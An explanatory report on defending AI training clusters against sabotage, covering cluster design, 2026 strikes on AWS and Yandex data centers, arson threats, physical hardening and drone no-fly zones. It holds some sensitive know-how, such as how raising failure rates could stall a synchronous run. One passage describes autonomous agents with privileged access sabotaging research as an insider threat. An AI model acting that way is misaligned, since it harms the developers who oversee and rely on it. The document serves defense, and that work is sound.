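# Protecting AI Training Clusters and Their Data Links Against Sabotage

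## What a training cluster consists of and what sabotage means

An AI training cluster is a group of thousands of specialized chips, joined by a fast network so that they train one model together. The chips that do the arithmetic of training are called accelerators, and are usually graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). They need a lot of electric power and cooling, and optical fiber to link the buildings that house them. Sabotage of a cluster is deliberate action to stop, damage, delay or corrupt its work. It differs from theft, in which someone copies the model or the know-how behind it and can leave the cluster running.

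The largest sites can now draw as much electricity as a big city; San Diego, for example, averages about 800 megawatts (MW). *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), which the research organization Epoch AI updated in November, ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, the power available to its computing hardware. Colossus 2 follows at about 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene at about 824 MW. Cooling requires additional power, for which Epoch AI usually allows 20 percent at a company like Amazon, and this would bring New Carlisle to roughly 1,240 MW at peak. The site figures are estimates from satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and about four in five should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the construction cost of such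 facilities at tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

A site is not the same as a cluster, though. Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data center, whether or not a network connects them, and one data center may run many separate jobs. Damage to a site may therefore not affect the most important training run, but damage to one building can stop a run that spans several.

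### One training step

*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a cluster that Meta built from 83,000 of Nvidia's GB200 GPUs in a 150 MW data center. The cluster has two networks. The front-end network is ordinary Ethernet and connects the GPUs to everything else, including the storage that holds the training data and the servers that prepare it. The back-end network connects the GPUs to each other at 800 gigabits per second per GPU, four times the front-end rate.

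A training step begins when a batch of data leaves storage and reaches the accelerators. They work in groups, each group holding a complete copy of the model and taking a different share of the data. In the notation of *SPARe* (2026), a paper on fault-tolerant training, group *i* takes the data share D<sub>i</sub> and computes a partial gradient g<sub>i</sub>. A gradient is a list of corrections, one for every adjustable parameter of the model, that would have made its errors on that data smaller. The groups send their partial gradients across the back-end network and add them up:

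g = g<sub>1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub> + … + g<sub>N</sub>

Every group ends with the same total. In the simplest form of training, each group then replaces its parameters w with w − ηg, where η is a small step size. All N copies are now identical again, and the next step can start.

A training step on Meta's largest clusters takes about 20 seconds, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). Every 100 steps, or about every 33 minutes, the cluster writes a checkpoint (a saved copy from which the run can restart) to storage. The checkpoint holds the model's parameters, the state of the optimizer (the program that turns gradients into updates) and a marker of how far the run has got through the data. Without the marker, a restarted run might skip some data or train on it twice.

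### The plant around the accelerators

Power reaches the chips through a tree of equipment. Transformers lower the voltage of the grid supply, and main switchboards divide the power among smaller switchboards, which feed the racks through power panels. Meta's 150 MW region has five buildings of about 30 MW, each with four halls, and three main switchboards serve each hall. The designers treat a hall as a failure domain, meaning that a fault inside it should stay there. There may be much less separation nearer the grid. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on connecting AI campuses to the grid, describes sites that put hundreds of megawatts to several gigawatts of load on a single substation. If the grid fails, batteries can carry equipment through the first moments and generators can then take over, for as much of the load as the operator has paid to cover.

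Nearly all of this power turns into heat. A GB200 can draw up to 1.2 kilowatts, too much for air cooling alone. Meta's buildings had no central liquid cooling, so engineers put two cooling racks beside each rack of GPUs. When cooling falls short, the accelerators slow down to prevent heat damage. Industrial computers, called operational technology (OT), control the pumps, switchgear and generators.

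Fiber runs between buildings as well as inside them because a cluster of more than 100,000 GPUs inevitably outgrows one building, according to Salpekar and colleagues. Administrators also use a separate management network to start, configure and repair machines, even when the main networks are down. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), identifies this network as a possible route for carrying out stolen models. The network probably matters at least as much for sabotage, because whoever controls it can switch machines off or change their settings.

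### Why one failure can halt the whole

No group can update its copy of the model until the gradients from every group have been summed. Engineers call this synchronous training. One slow accelerator slows all the others, which is why Ardestani and colleagues lower the power limit for every accelerator on an overloaded panel together instead of letting each rack manage its own limit. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modeling the performance of training systems, describes how the failure of a single GPU can halt an entire job and force a restart.

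Ordinary breakdowns already waste GPU time. With 32,000 GPUs, Meta lost 3 to 5 percent of its GPU time to failures. For 100,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues estimate 18 minutes between failures and up to 10 minutes to recover from each, which leaves as few as 8 useful minutes in every 18, or 44 percent. This doesn't count the time a restarted run spends repeating the steps completed since the last checkpoint.

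A training cluster can limit the effect of a hardware failure by letting copies of the model fail separately. In this design, the cluster consists of 10 to 20 replicas, each inside one building. When a GPU dies, only its own replica stops while the others keep training. In a run with 98,000 GPUs, this cut the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful training time to 80 percent. The design protects against the loss of a server, and perhaps of a data hall. It does little against a fault that reaches every replica at once, such as the loss of a shared power supply, after which the operator has to resume from the stored checkpoint.

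When a training job halts, even because of a software problem, the sudden drop in power demand can affect the grid. According to *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on smoothing such swings, large clusters may shed 80 to 95 percent of their load in fractions of a second, and a fault or stall in the job is one of the causes.

### How sabotage differs from theft

Security engineers protect three properties of a system. Confidentiality means that only authorized people can read the data, integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the results, and availability means that the system runs when its users need it. Sabotage breaks integrity or availability, whereas theft breaks confidentiality.

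Theft and sabotage may start with the same kind of break-in, but a thief who wants a model's weights (its learned parameters) also has to move a very large file out of the building. In its study of how to protect weights, the US research organization RAND (2024) treats that size as a help to the defender because it makes copying easier to notice or prevent. A saboteur doesn't have to take anything out, and may not need to get in at all.

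The damage can take four forms, of which stopping a run is usually the mildest. If the equipment and the checkpoints survive, the operator loses the work since the last checkpoint and the time it takes to restart. Restarting takes minutes after a server failure, but could take much longer if engineers first have to find out what an intruder touched.

Sabotage that destroys capacity takes out the machines, the power transformers or the building. A checkpoint stored elsewhere may preserve the model, but the company then has nothing to run it on. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. This is a rough guide to how long replacement would take, assuming chips and electrical equipment are available to buy.

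A saboteur can delay training repeatedly without doing major damage. Suppose a saboteur doubled the failure rate of a fully synchronous cluster like Meta's, from one failure every 18 minutes to one every 9. Recovery takes 10 minutes, so the run would make no progress. With separate replicas and 3-minute stalls, the same failure rate would still leave about two-thirds of the time for training. Clusters of this size break down so often that the operator might attribute the extra failures to bad luck.

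An attacker can also corrupt the result without being noticed. The run finishes on time, but the model is worse than it should be or has some behavior the attacker planted. Every checkpoint saved after the corruption may contain it too, so returning to the latest one would not help. Even accidental errors, which nobody is trying to hide, can be hard to find. Meta's engineers traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors, including wrong results that raised no alarm, to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days.

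### Who might attack a cluster

Criminals mostly want money. Their usual form of sabotage is ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data until the victim pays. The owner of an idle cluster worth billions has good reason to pay quickly. Criminals may also get into a cluster through a supplier. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025) cites a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment to data centers.

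Extremists may want publicity or want AI development to stop. RAND puts well-resourced terrorist organizations in the same class as criminal syndicates, but that ranking concerns the theft of models, whereas arson can be committed without a large budget or a password.

Insiders have the least money of the possible attackers but the best access. An employee or contractor may act out of grievance or conviction, for pay, or for a foreign intelligence service that has recruited or planted them. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many threats but generally agreed that the insider threat deserves significant effort.

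States have the people, money and time to prepare sabotage years ahead. IAPS warns of tampering with cables, cooling or power systems before installation. A state's motive may be strategic. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a possible world in which countries sabotage one another's AI projects, or threaten to, because a large lead in AI could upset the balance of power. They argue that the threat would work only if security were good enough to keep models from non-state actors but weak enough for rival states to monitor and interfere with the projects. They call the stability of that arrangement ambiguous and its risk of war high.

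Autonomous agents are AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps, without a person approving each step. Any of the attackers above could use them. An agent may also do damage while pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. Developers give their own agents credentials and let them run code, so such an agent would have privileged access. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft, classes models that sabotage research as a distinct form of insider threat.

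### RAND's security levels

RAND's scale from SL1 to SL5 is the common measure of AI security. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker, which RAND defines by the size of the operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the definitions.

| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Approximate limit of the operation |
|---|---|---|
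| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money and skill but significant access |
| SL4 | Leading state institutions, in standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million, plus state resources |
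| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its class of attacker, or most of that class's operations, while for SL5, the highest level, RAND requires only that one could plausibly claim this. The levels are based on expert judgment. RAND interviewed 32 people, estimated how feasible each of 38 attack methods was for each class of attacker, and generally assigned a countermeasure to the lowest level whose attackers could use the method. Opinions varied more about states than about weaker attackers.

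A level also means little unless one knows which asset it protects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set separate levels for algorithmic insights, the techniques behind a model, and a company could reasonably hold its weights at level 4 and its insights at level 2. In an undated talk, *Security*, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 for model weights and moving toward SL3.

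The scale only partly measures protection against sabotage. RAND focused "exclusively" on the theft, copying or mimicry of weights, and called integrity and availability important but outside its scope. It left out the poisoning of training data because a thief is unlikely to need it. Its list of attack methods includes armed break-ins and military takeover as ways of reaching the weights, but not strikes from a distance or cuts to the power supply. Many of the countermeasures still help against sabotage. Strict access control, supplier checks and insider-threat programs hinder a saboteur as much as a thief.

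Some security rules put secrecy ahead of availability. At the highest level for algorithmic insights, for example, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow no exceptions to the rules even when systems are down. A cluster could therefore rank high on RAND's scale and still be vulnerable to an arsonist with the budget of an SL1 amateur. The draft SL5 standard partly closes this gap by listing integrity and availability as objectives alongside confidentiality, and by setting different building rules depending on whether the operator fears only theft or also sabotage.

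## What drones, missiles and arson have done to data centers

2026 was the first year in which armed forces repeatedly bombed data centers. Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States all did so. Most of the sites ran cloud services, which rent computing and storage to other companies, and only a few are known to have trained AI models. Even so, these attacks are the best evidence of what happens to a computing site when a drone or missile hits it.

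### Amazon's sites in the Gulf

Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian Shahed drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Debris from another strike damaged a third, in Bahrain, the same morning, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, an analysis by the British defense think tank RUSI. AWS is Amazon's cloud business. Iran was retaliating for a US and Israeli attack that had begun that weekend.

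The blasts caused only part of the damage. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) quotes AWS's March 2 statement, which lists structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from fighting the fires. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that debris started the fires and that local fire crews shut off both the power and the generators while they put them out. Backup generators can't keep a data center running when firefighters need them off too. In Bahrain, the drone landed near the building, but the operator still lost power there for a long time.

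AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network, so a fault in one zone shouldn't spread to others. This works well when one building fails, but on March 1 the drones hit two of the UAE's three zones, and about 60 AWS services failed or were degraded. All the zones in a region are within 100 km of each other, which keeps the connections between them fast but puts them within reach of the same attack.

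The damage was worse than early reports suggested. AWS at first blamed the outage on connectivity and power problems. Two days after the strikes, it said recovery in the UAE was progressing, and Chan described the disruption as localized and limited. By April 30, the company expected repairs to take several months. It still listed 37 services as disrupted and had stopped billing customers in the region, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

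Bahrain fared worse because the attacks there continued. In April AWS lost a second zone, which took its whole Bahrain region offline. Tom's Hardware reports in *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* that cruise missiles later hit the site and that Iranian state media claimed it had been destroyed. Egypt Independent dates a second missile attack there to late July and says Amazon declined to comment.

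On September 15, more than six months after the first strikes, AWS announced that it could not recover any data customers had stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the three UAE zones (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones. All three were therefore affected, although drones had struck only two in March. AWS said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand".

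AWS began advising customers to move after its first Bahrain zone failed in March, and most did so before the second failed in April, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Those moves probably saved more data than any repair did. Neither AWS nor Iran has published how much was lost, according to Centrum.cz's *Cloud není připraven na válku*. The same article gives a second-hand figure of $150 million for AWS's credits to customers by the end of April, which is only a small part of the cost.

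Availability zones would do little to protect a synchronous training run. A bank can keep a second copy of its payment system running in another zone, but a training run can move there only if that zone has a free cluster of similar size. Few companies would leave tens of thousands of accelerators idle for that purpose.

The strikes may also have slowed the construction of AI capacity at sites that were not hit. After the attacks, the UAE is revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus and considering whether to disperse the buildings or put some underground. OpenAI was expected to take a fifth of the campus, but more than a year after the announcement nobody had signed a lease. The attacks may not be the only reason, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that insurance in the region has become more expensive and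 that Iran has explicitly threatened the campus.

### Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers

Russia began striking Ukrainian data centers on September 23. Within about two weeks it had damaged or destroyed sites belonging to at least eight companies, some of them more than once, according to Meduza's *Ukraine strikes Yandex data center housing two of the company's supercomputers* (2026). The Russian Defense Ministry claimed the sites handled intelligence data for the Ukrainian armed forces.

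Little public information exists about what failed inside these buildings. *جنگ بر سر قدرت پردازش*, the Iranian agency Mehr News' summary of a TIME report, mentions interruptions to television and internet access. Servers for some popular file-sharing websites also went down, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers*.

The most detailed case is MiroHost, a web hosting company whose Kyiv data center Russia destroyed on the first day. According to Stokel-Walker's *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, the company's president, Oleksandr Olshansky, drove to the site and found a column of black smoke. His staff had been sheltering elsewhere. Only about one client in 20 was affected, because MiroHost had reserved enough computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia to replace its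 Ukrainian equipment.

MiroHost kept most of its service after losing its building, whereas AWS had an outage of many months after its buildings were damaged. The comparison makes MiroHost look slightly better than it should, because the company itself reported how much service it kept, and websites are small and easy to move. Still, it suggests that physical damage alone doesn't reliably predict how much service an operator will lose.

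### Ukrainian strikes on Yandex

Ukraine struck back at Yandex, sometimes called Russia's Google, hitting three of its five large data centers with drones. The drones hit the data center in Sasovo on the night of October 7–8, the one in Kaluga the following night, and the one in Vladimir on the night of October 10–11. The Sasovo data center is on the grounds of a machine-tool plant, so there is some doubt about the intended target there.

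The attack on Sasovo caused a fire and forced Yandex to suspend a site with tens of thousands of servers. Cyprus Mail reports that the company could not say that day whether it could restore the equipment. The Vladimir site also stopped completely. Customers had trouble using Yandex's payment, taxi, food delivery and music services. Shops, the state railway and news agencies that depended on its infrastructure also had problems.

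According to UA.News' *Drone strikes could have disabled all three of Yandex's supercomputers*, a person familiar with Yandex's systems told the Russian outlet The Bell that losing one data center need not be critical, but losing three could endanger the core services. The first strike alone led to 58,268 complaints on one outage tracker in 24 hours.

Yandex restored its key services only toward the end of October, about three weeks after the first strike. On December 2 it described the work in a live broadcast, which the Russian business daily Vedomosti summarized in *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026). Engineers opened a new cloud zone in 13 days, a job that normally takes months. For Yandex Disk, the file storage service, they rebuilt racks of drives and then repaired fragments of damaged files, which took several weeks.

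Yandex reported that users regained access to 99.99 percent of the data on Disk, and by November 30 it had not confirmed any case in which every copy of a file was lost. It said cloud customers regained more than 97 percent of their data, and those who had used its backup tools lost nothing. The unrecovered share, up to 3 percent, could still be a lot of data at a provider this large, and Yandex has an interest in presenting the recovery as a success. Even so, it seems to have salvaged far more from its damaged racks than AWS could in Bahrain.

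### The fate of the Yandex supercomputers

Two of the three sites did AI work as well as ordinary cloud computing. They held Yandex's three supercomputers, with Chervonenkis and Lyapunov in Sasovo and Galushkin in Vladimir. The machines date from 2021 and use Nvidia A100 accelerators. Yandex used them to train neural networks, including its language model YandexGPT. They are the closest thing to a current training cluster that anyone is known to have bombed, but they were small by comparison. By June 2026 Chervonenkis, the fastest, had slipped to 101st place in the Top500 ranking of supercomputers.

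T-invariant, an independent Russian science outlet, concluded from interviews with four specialists that all three had probably suffered serious damage from fire and smoke. Meduza (2026) republished its account. The argument starts with Yandex's direct free cooling, in which fans draw in outside air, filter it and blow it across the servers. If a fire is burning nearby, the fans may also draw in soot and ash.

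Soot contains carbon, which conducts electricity, so a layer of fine particles can bridge the narrow gaps between the conducting tracks on a modern circuit board and cause short circuits that burn it out. Combustion products can also corrode the metal more slowly. A machine could therefore fail even if no flame came near it. The specialists thought cleaning might take months and replacing ruined Nvidia chips might take years because of shortages.

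Yandex does use outdoor air for cooling. Puzyrevskiy, the chief technology officer of its cloud division, writes in *Infrastructure updates* that outdoor air cools the racks in both winter and summer at a newer site in the Vladimir region. The rest of the account is the specialists' inference about what smoke would do to such a building, and they acknowledged that much depended on the condition of the filters.

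Yandex contradicted the account on October 26, less than two weeks after Meduza published it. The company said that the supercomputers were undamaged and that it was already installing them at new locations, according to the Russian technology news site CNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» уцелели после атак БПЛА. Их разворачивают в новых локациях* (2026). Yandex gave no date for restarting them. Vedomosti's summary of the December broadcast covers file storage, the cloud, payments and taxis, but not the supercomputers.

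Yandex's account is probably more reliable on this point than the four specialists', because its engineers could open the racks and the specialists could not. But Yandex had reasons to play down the damage, since its shares fell more than 3 percent after the first strike and sanctions would make lost A100s very hard to replace. A company is unlikely to move wrecked machines, though Yandex may be moving only the parts that survived. The best public evidence for its account would be the machines running again at close to their old speed.

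The dispute matters less than it seems for protecting a training cluster, because an attacker can interrupt training without damaging any accelerators. Even if every chip in Sasovo survived, the machines there had been out of use for at least 18 days by October 26, and Yandex had to find another site for them.

It is unclear how far the soot problem extends to newer clusters. The specialists expected liquid-cooled parts to survive a fire better, but some liquid-cooling systems still release their heat into the air in the hall. Yandex began adding cooling racks of this kind in the summer of 2026, and Meta's GB200 cluster has similar ones. These halls still need a large flow of air, so their exposure to soot depends partly on whether that air comes from outside.

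Ukraine struck two more Russian sites that month with far less visible effect. On October 14 a drone hit a data center in the Saratov region belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. A Sberbank executive said services continued as normal, according to Antena 3's *De ce atacurile ucrainene asupra centrelor de date reprezintă o problemă gravă*. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the site as still under construction, which would explain the lack of disruption. Four days later a drone hit a data center of the internet company VK near St. Petersburg, and VK also reported no interruption.

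### How many attacks, and who reports the damage

Any total for 2026 depends on whether one counts companies, buildings or strikes. Egypt Independent reported that Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centers in the Gulf region by early August. Meduza's figure for Ukraine is eight companies, and five Russian sites are described above. Together these make at least 18 data centers, provided that no two of the Ukrainian companies shared a building. The number of strikes must be higher, since several sites were hit more than once.

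Reports differ on how many data centers in Iran were attacked and by whom. Egypt Independent refers to a single American attack on an Iranian data center, while UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, citing a March Bloomberg report, says the United States and Israel hit data centers in Tehran. UNN adds that the sites had links to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. There is almost no public account of what the strikes damaged.

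Nearly every damage report comes from someone with an interest in how bad the damage looks. Cloud companies want to keep their customers, and governments at war want their own strikes to look effective and the enemy's to look feeble or criminal. In mid-October the security researcher Oleg Shakirov told Politico, according to Antena 3, that nobody really knew how bad the damage to Yandex was. He inferred that it was considerable because two of the sites were still down. This is a sensible approach because outsiders can observe an outage directly but usually can't inspect the damaged buildings.

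The method works much less well for AI training. Millions of people notice when a payment app stops, but a company that loses a training run has no customers waiting for it and may never disclose the loss. It's equally hard to tell what the attackers gained. The Intercept (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the Amazon sites had any military use and unknown whether the strikes hindered any armed force.

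War also made the damage harder to repair. AWS was trying to rebuild while Iran was still firing at Bahrain, and Yandex had to look for replacement equipment under sanctions. Recovery might be much faster after a single strike that did the same physical damage to a cluster in a country at peace. It might also be slower, because a large training campus concentrates its equipment in one place, while Yandex and AWS had spread theirs over several.

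### Arson, shootings and threats by opponents of data centers

Opponents of AI have so far done much less to data centers than armies have. *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026), a briefing from The Soufan Center, a security research organization, describes two attacks in the United States in April 2026. On April 6 someone fired 13 bullets into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a proposed data center, and left a note that read "no data centers". Within days, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to force his way in and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside.

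Neither attack touched a data center. The man from Texas had belonged to a group that wants to pause AI development, and that group and many others critical of AI distanced themselves from his actions. The briefing also cites the researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who expects that as executives improve their security, attackers will turn to easier targets, namely the local officials who decide on building permits and usually have no guards. By the same logic, attackers might turn to unfinished sites, substations or delivery trucks, though there is no sign yet that they have.

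A Soufan Center briefing, based on reading and automated collection of anti-AI posts, found that the most common threat online is physical sabotage of planned or working data centers. It describes the violent comments as few but increasing. It gives no totals, so the rate of increase is unclear. Such posts are evidence of anger and perhaps of an audience for an attack, but very few of the people who write them will ever attempt one. They are also distinct from ordinary opposition, which by the end of 2025 included hundreds of local groups in 42 US states.

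Protesters have burned a data center at least once, for reasons unrelated to AI. During Nepal's 2025 protests over corruption, inequality and unemployment, demonstrators set fire to the Satungal data center in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country. The Soufan Center's *As Data Centers Proliferate, Anti-AI Resistance Has the Potential to Turn Violent* (2025) notes that Satungal was not an AI site, but treats the attack as a warning that data centers could become symbolic targets.

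A fire can do as much damage to a data center as a missile. DW reports that a large fire at a data center in Strasbourg in March 2021 took down more than 3.6 million websites, and that many customers permanently lost their data because their backups were in the same building. An arsonist would still have to get past the fences, guards and cameras, which were useless against Iran's drones but are designed to stop intruders on foot.

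## Hardening the buildings and enforcing exclusion zones

Security planners treat physical protection as a sequence of deterrence, detection, delay and response. Guards, lights and the prospect of prison deter some people from trying, though they probably work better on an arsonist, who has to think about arrest, than on a government at war. Sensors detect those who try anyway, and barriers delay them until responders can arrive to stop them.

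### Delay must outlast the response

A site stops an intruder only if the delay after detection is longer than the response. Let T<sub>delay</sub> be the time the intruder still needs after the alarm, T<sub>assess</sub> the time guards need to find out what set it off, and T<sub>respond</sub> the time they then need to arrive and stop the intruder. The rule is:

T<sub>delay</sub> > T<sub>assess</sub> + T<sub>respond</sub>

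A barrier gives guards time to respond only if it delays the intruder after the alarm sounds. Suppose an intruder takes one minute to get through a fence and four to force a door, and guards need three minutes to check the alarm and get there. If a sensor raises the alarm when the intruder starts on the fence, the guards arrive two minutes before the door gives way. If the only alarm sounds when the door opens, they arrive three minutes too late, even though the fence and door are just as strong.

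Fences don't slow a drone, so the delay between detection and arrival is the detection distance divided by the drone's speed. The table shows this delay for a drone at 185 km/h, roughly the speed of an Iranian Shahed, and for a small quadcopter at 20 meters per second.

| Detection distance | Drone at 185 km/h | Quadcopter at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 600 m | 12 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 1.85 km (one nautical mile) | 36 seconds | 93 seconds |
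| 5 km | 97 seconds | 250 seconds |

In 12 seconds, a guard could look at a screen and shout a warning. Doing more would require a defense that is already switched on and an operator with standing permission to use it. Thirty seconds might let a practiced operator confirm the drone on camera and try once to stop it. In 97 seconds, the operator could also check whether the flight was authorized and might have time for a second attempt, while staff moved away from the outer walls and the building's air intakes closed.

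By the same calculation, if checking takes 20 seconds and stopping the drone takes 30, the site has to detect a 185 km/h drone about 2.6 km away. Police who have to drive there would arrive too late, since a car at 100 km/h takes three minutes to cover 5 km.

### From the perimeter to the halls

Distance is good protection against a bomb in a vehicle, and cheap if the operator already owns the land. Blast pressure falls steeply with distance. Under the cube-root rule that engineers use to compare explosions, a charge eight times as large produces roughly the same peak pressure at twice the distance. Bollards, ditches and heavy gates keep vehicles away from the building. An ordinary fence delays a person on foot only briefly, so much of its value comes from the sensors mounted on it.

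Large campuses have long perimeters to watch. The UAE campus that Iran threatened was originally planned to cover ten square miles, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A square of that size would have a boundary of about 20 km. A drone at 185 km/h would take about 50 seconds to fly from the edge to the middle, but it could reach a building at the edge almost at once. This is a reason to put the buildings that are hardest to replace in the center.

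Generators, transformers and cooling units often stand outdoors, where they are easier to reach than the accelerators. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report from the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, states that protesters and anti-AI groups have launched homemade explosives at such equipment. It gives no site or date for these attacks, so it is weak evidence of how often they happen. Peter Judge of the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, recommends protective screens around generators and ventilation units. He also suggests nets or hanging screens to obstruct aerial reconnaissance, as Stokel-Walker reports. A net might also catch a small quadcopter, but it would probably do little against a Shahed drone, which weighs about 200 kg.

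Inside the buildings, fire does much of the damage. Architects divide buildings into fire compartments, with walls and doors that can hold back a fire for a set time, often an hour or more. In a training cluster, it makes sense for the compartments to follow the layout of the power supply and the network, so that a fire in one hall disables only that hall. The operator can also arrange for firefighters to cut the power to one building at a time, because on a campus with a single shutoff, a fire in one building could stop them all. These measures limit how far a fire spreads, but they won't save a hall that is hit directly. MiroHost's president, Oleksandr Olshansky, told Stokel-Walker that no fire suppression system is meant for a direct hit by a bomb, missile or drone.

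Smoke can spread to halls that the fire doesn't reach. Sensors in the air intakes can close dampers (flaps in the ducts) before soot settles on the circuit boards. In a hall that cools its chips with outside air, closing the dampers also stops the cooling, so the operator has to shut the machines down quickly. An orderly shutdown is still much cheaper than replacing the accelerators. Halls that carry their heat outdoors in sealed liquid pipes need less outside air, so they could keep their dampers closed longer.

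Putting the halls underground would protect the accelerators best, but Olshansky doubts that building a data center deep enough is realistic. An underground site that draws hundreds of megawatts would still need large cooling equipment on the surface, along with transformers and generators. A strike on this equipment would stop the training run, so burial does more to protect the chips than to keep the cluster running.

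These layers are all designed to stop outsiders, but an insider with a badge can walk through them. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insiders caused five times as many breaches as outsiders. It adds that no federal rule requires background checks for people with access to AI data centers. An operator can still give each hall and electrical room its own access list and forbid anyone to work there alone, which gives it some chance to detect and delay an employee who tries to sabotage the equipment.

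The response usually depends on people the operator doesn't employ. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* argues that local police should help plan for a site before it opens, because the nearest department may have only a handful of officers available. Mike Chapman, the sheriff of Loudoun County, Virginia, which has many data centers, wants operators and emergency services to rehearse together, testing whether a dispatcher can reach the right person at 2 a.m. and whether responders can get through the gates. Under the timing rule, any delay at a locked gate counts as part of the response time.

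### Where a no-fly zone begins and ends

An exclusion zone needs a marked boundary, sensors to detect a breach, legal power to act on it and a means of stopping the intruder. On land, a private operator can meet most of these needs with a fence, cameras, trespass law and guards. At sea, states may set up similar zones around cables. In the air, an American data center company can legally do little beyond installing some sensors.

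Even getting an exclusion zone is hard for a private company. Companies currently need a government sponsor for a flight restriction over their site, according to the law firm Venable's *FAA Releases Section 2209 Proposed Rule on Drone Flight Restrictions* (2026). In 2016, Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in section 2209 of an aviation law, to let operators apply for themselves. The agency did not publish its proposed rule, *Designation Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity* (2026), until May 2026. It later moved the comment deadline to August 5, according to Crowell & Moring's *A Busy Week for Aviation Regulatory Developments*, and does not appear to have issued a final rule since.

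Under the proposal, a zone could extend no farther than the operator's property line and generally no higher than 400 feet (122 m). It would be only a legal marking. According to the FAA, it would not authorize a site to take control of a drone or destroy one, or exempt the site from criminal laws that limit detection equipment. Its main use would be to keep law-abiding pilots out so that guards could concentrate on the drones that came in anyway. The standard zone would still admit some commercial drones if they crossed quickly, notified the site and broadcast Remote ID, a radio signal that identifies a drone and gives its position. A stricter version would prohibit nearly all drone flights, but a private site would need the FAA or a federal security agency to sponsor it.

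An exclusion zone that starts at the property line gives defenders little time to respond. If the nearest hall stands 600 m inside the line, a fast drone can reach it 12 seconds after entering the zone. AVweb's *New Drone Restrictions In Place Along Southern Border* reports that an FAA restriction along the Mexican border reaches one nautical mile inland. The same depth around a data center would give 36 seconds. Sensors can detect a drone before it crosses the property line, but it may still be flying legally at that point. The FAA has asked for comments on whether some sites should get wider zones.

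A training cluster might not qualify under the proposed criteria, which cover data centers whose loss could have a debilitating effect on national security, defense or critical government operations, or on several other sectors that depend on their services. Few such sectors depend on a site that only trains models, so its operator would probably have to justify protection on national security grounds. The power equipment might get protection more easily. The FAA would accept applications from power plants of at least 500 MW and substations of at least 500 kilovolts (345 in most of Texas) regardless of what they supply, provided they met the rule's general tests of need and importance.

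### Sensors

Applicants would also need guards, restricted access, security monitoring and a Remote ID receiver. The receiver is the cheapest sensor and the easiest to defeat, since it detects only drones that broadcast a Remote ID signal. Other sensors have different blind spots.

| Sensor | What it detects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remote ID receiver | The identity and position that compliant drones broadcast | Misses any drone that doesn't broadcast |
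| Radio receiver | Control and video signals, sometimes also the pilot's position | Misses drones that send no signal |
| Radar | Objects that reflect radio waves, by day or night | Can confuse small drones with birds; buildings and hills hide low flights |
| Microphones | The sound of engines and propellers | Short range, and a data center's own fans and generators are loud |
| Cameras | A drone's shape and sometimes its payload | Fog, darkness and a narrow field of view |

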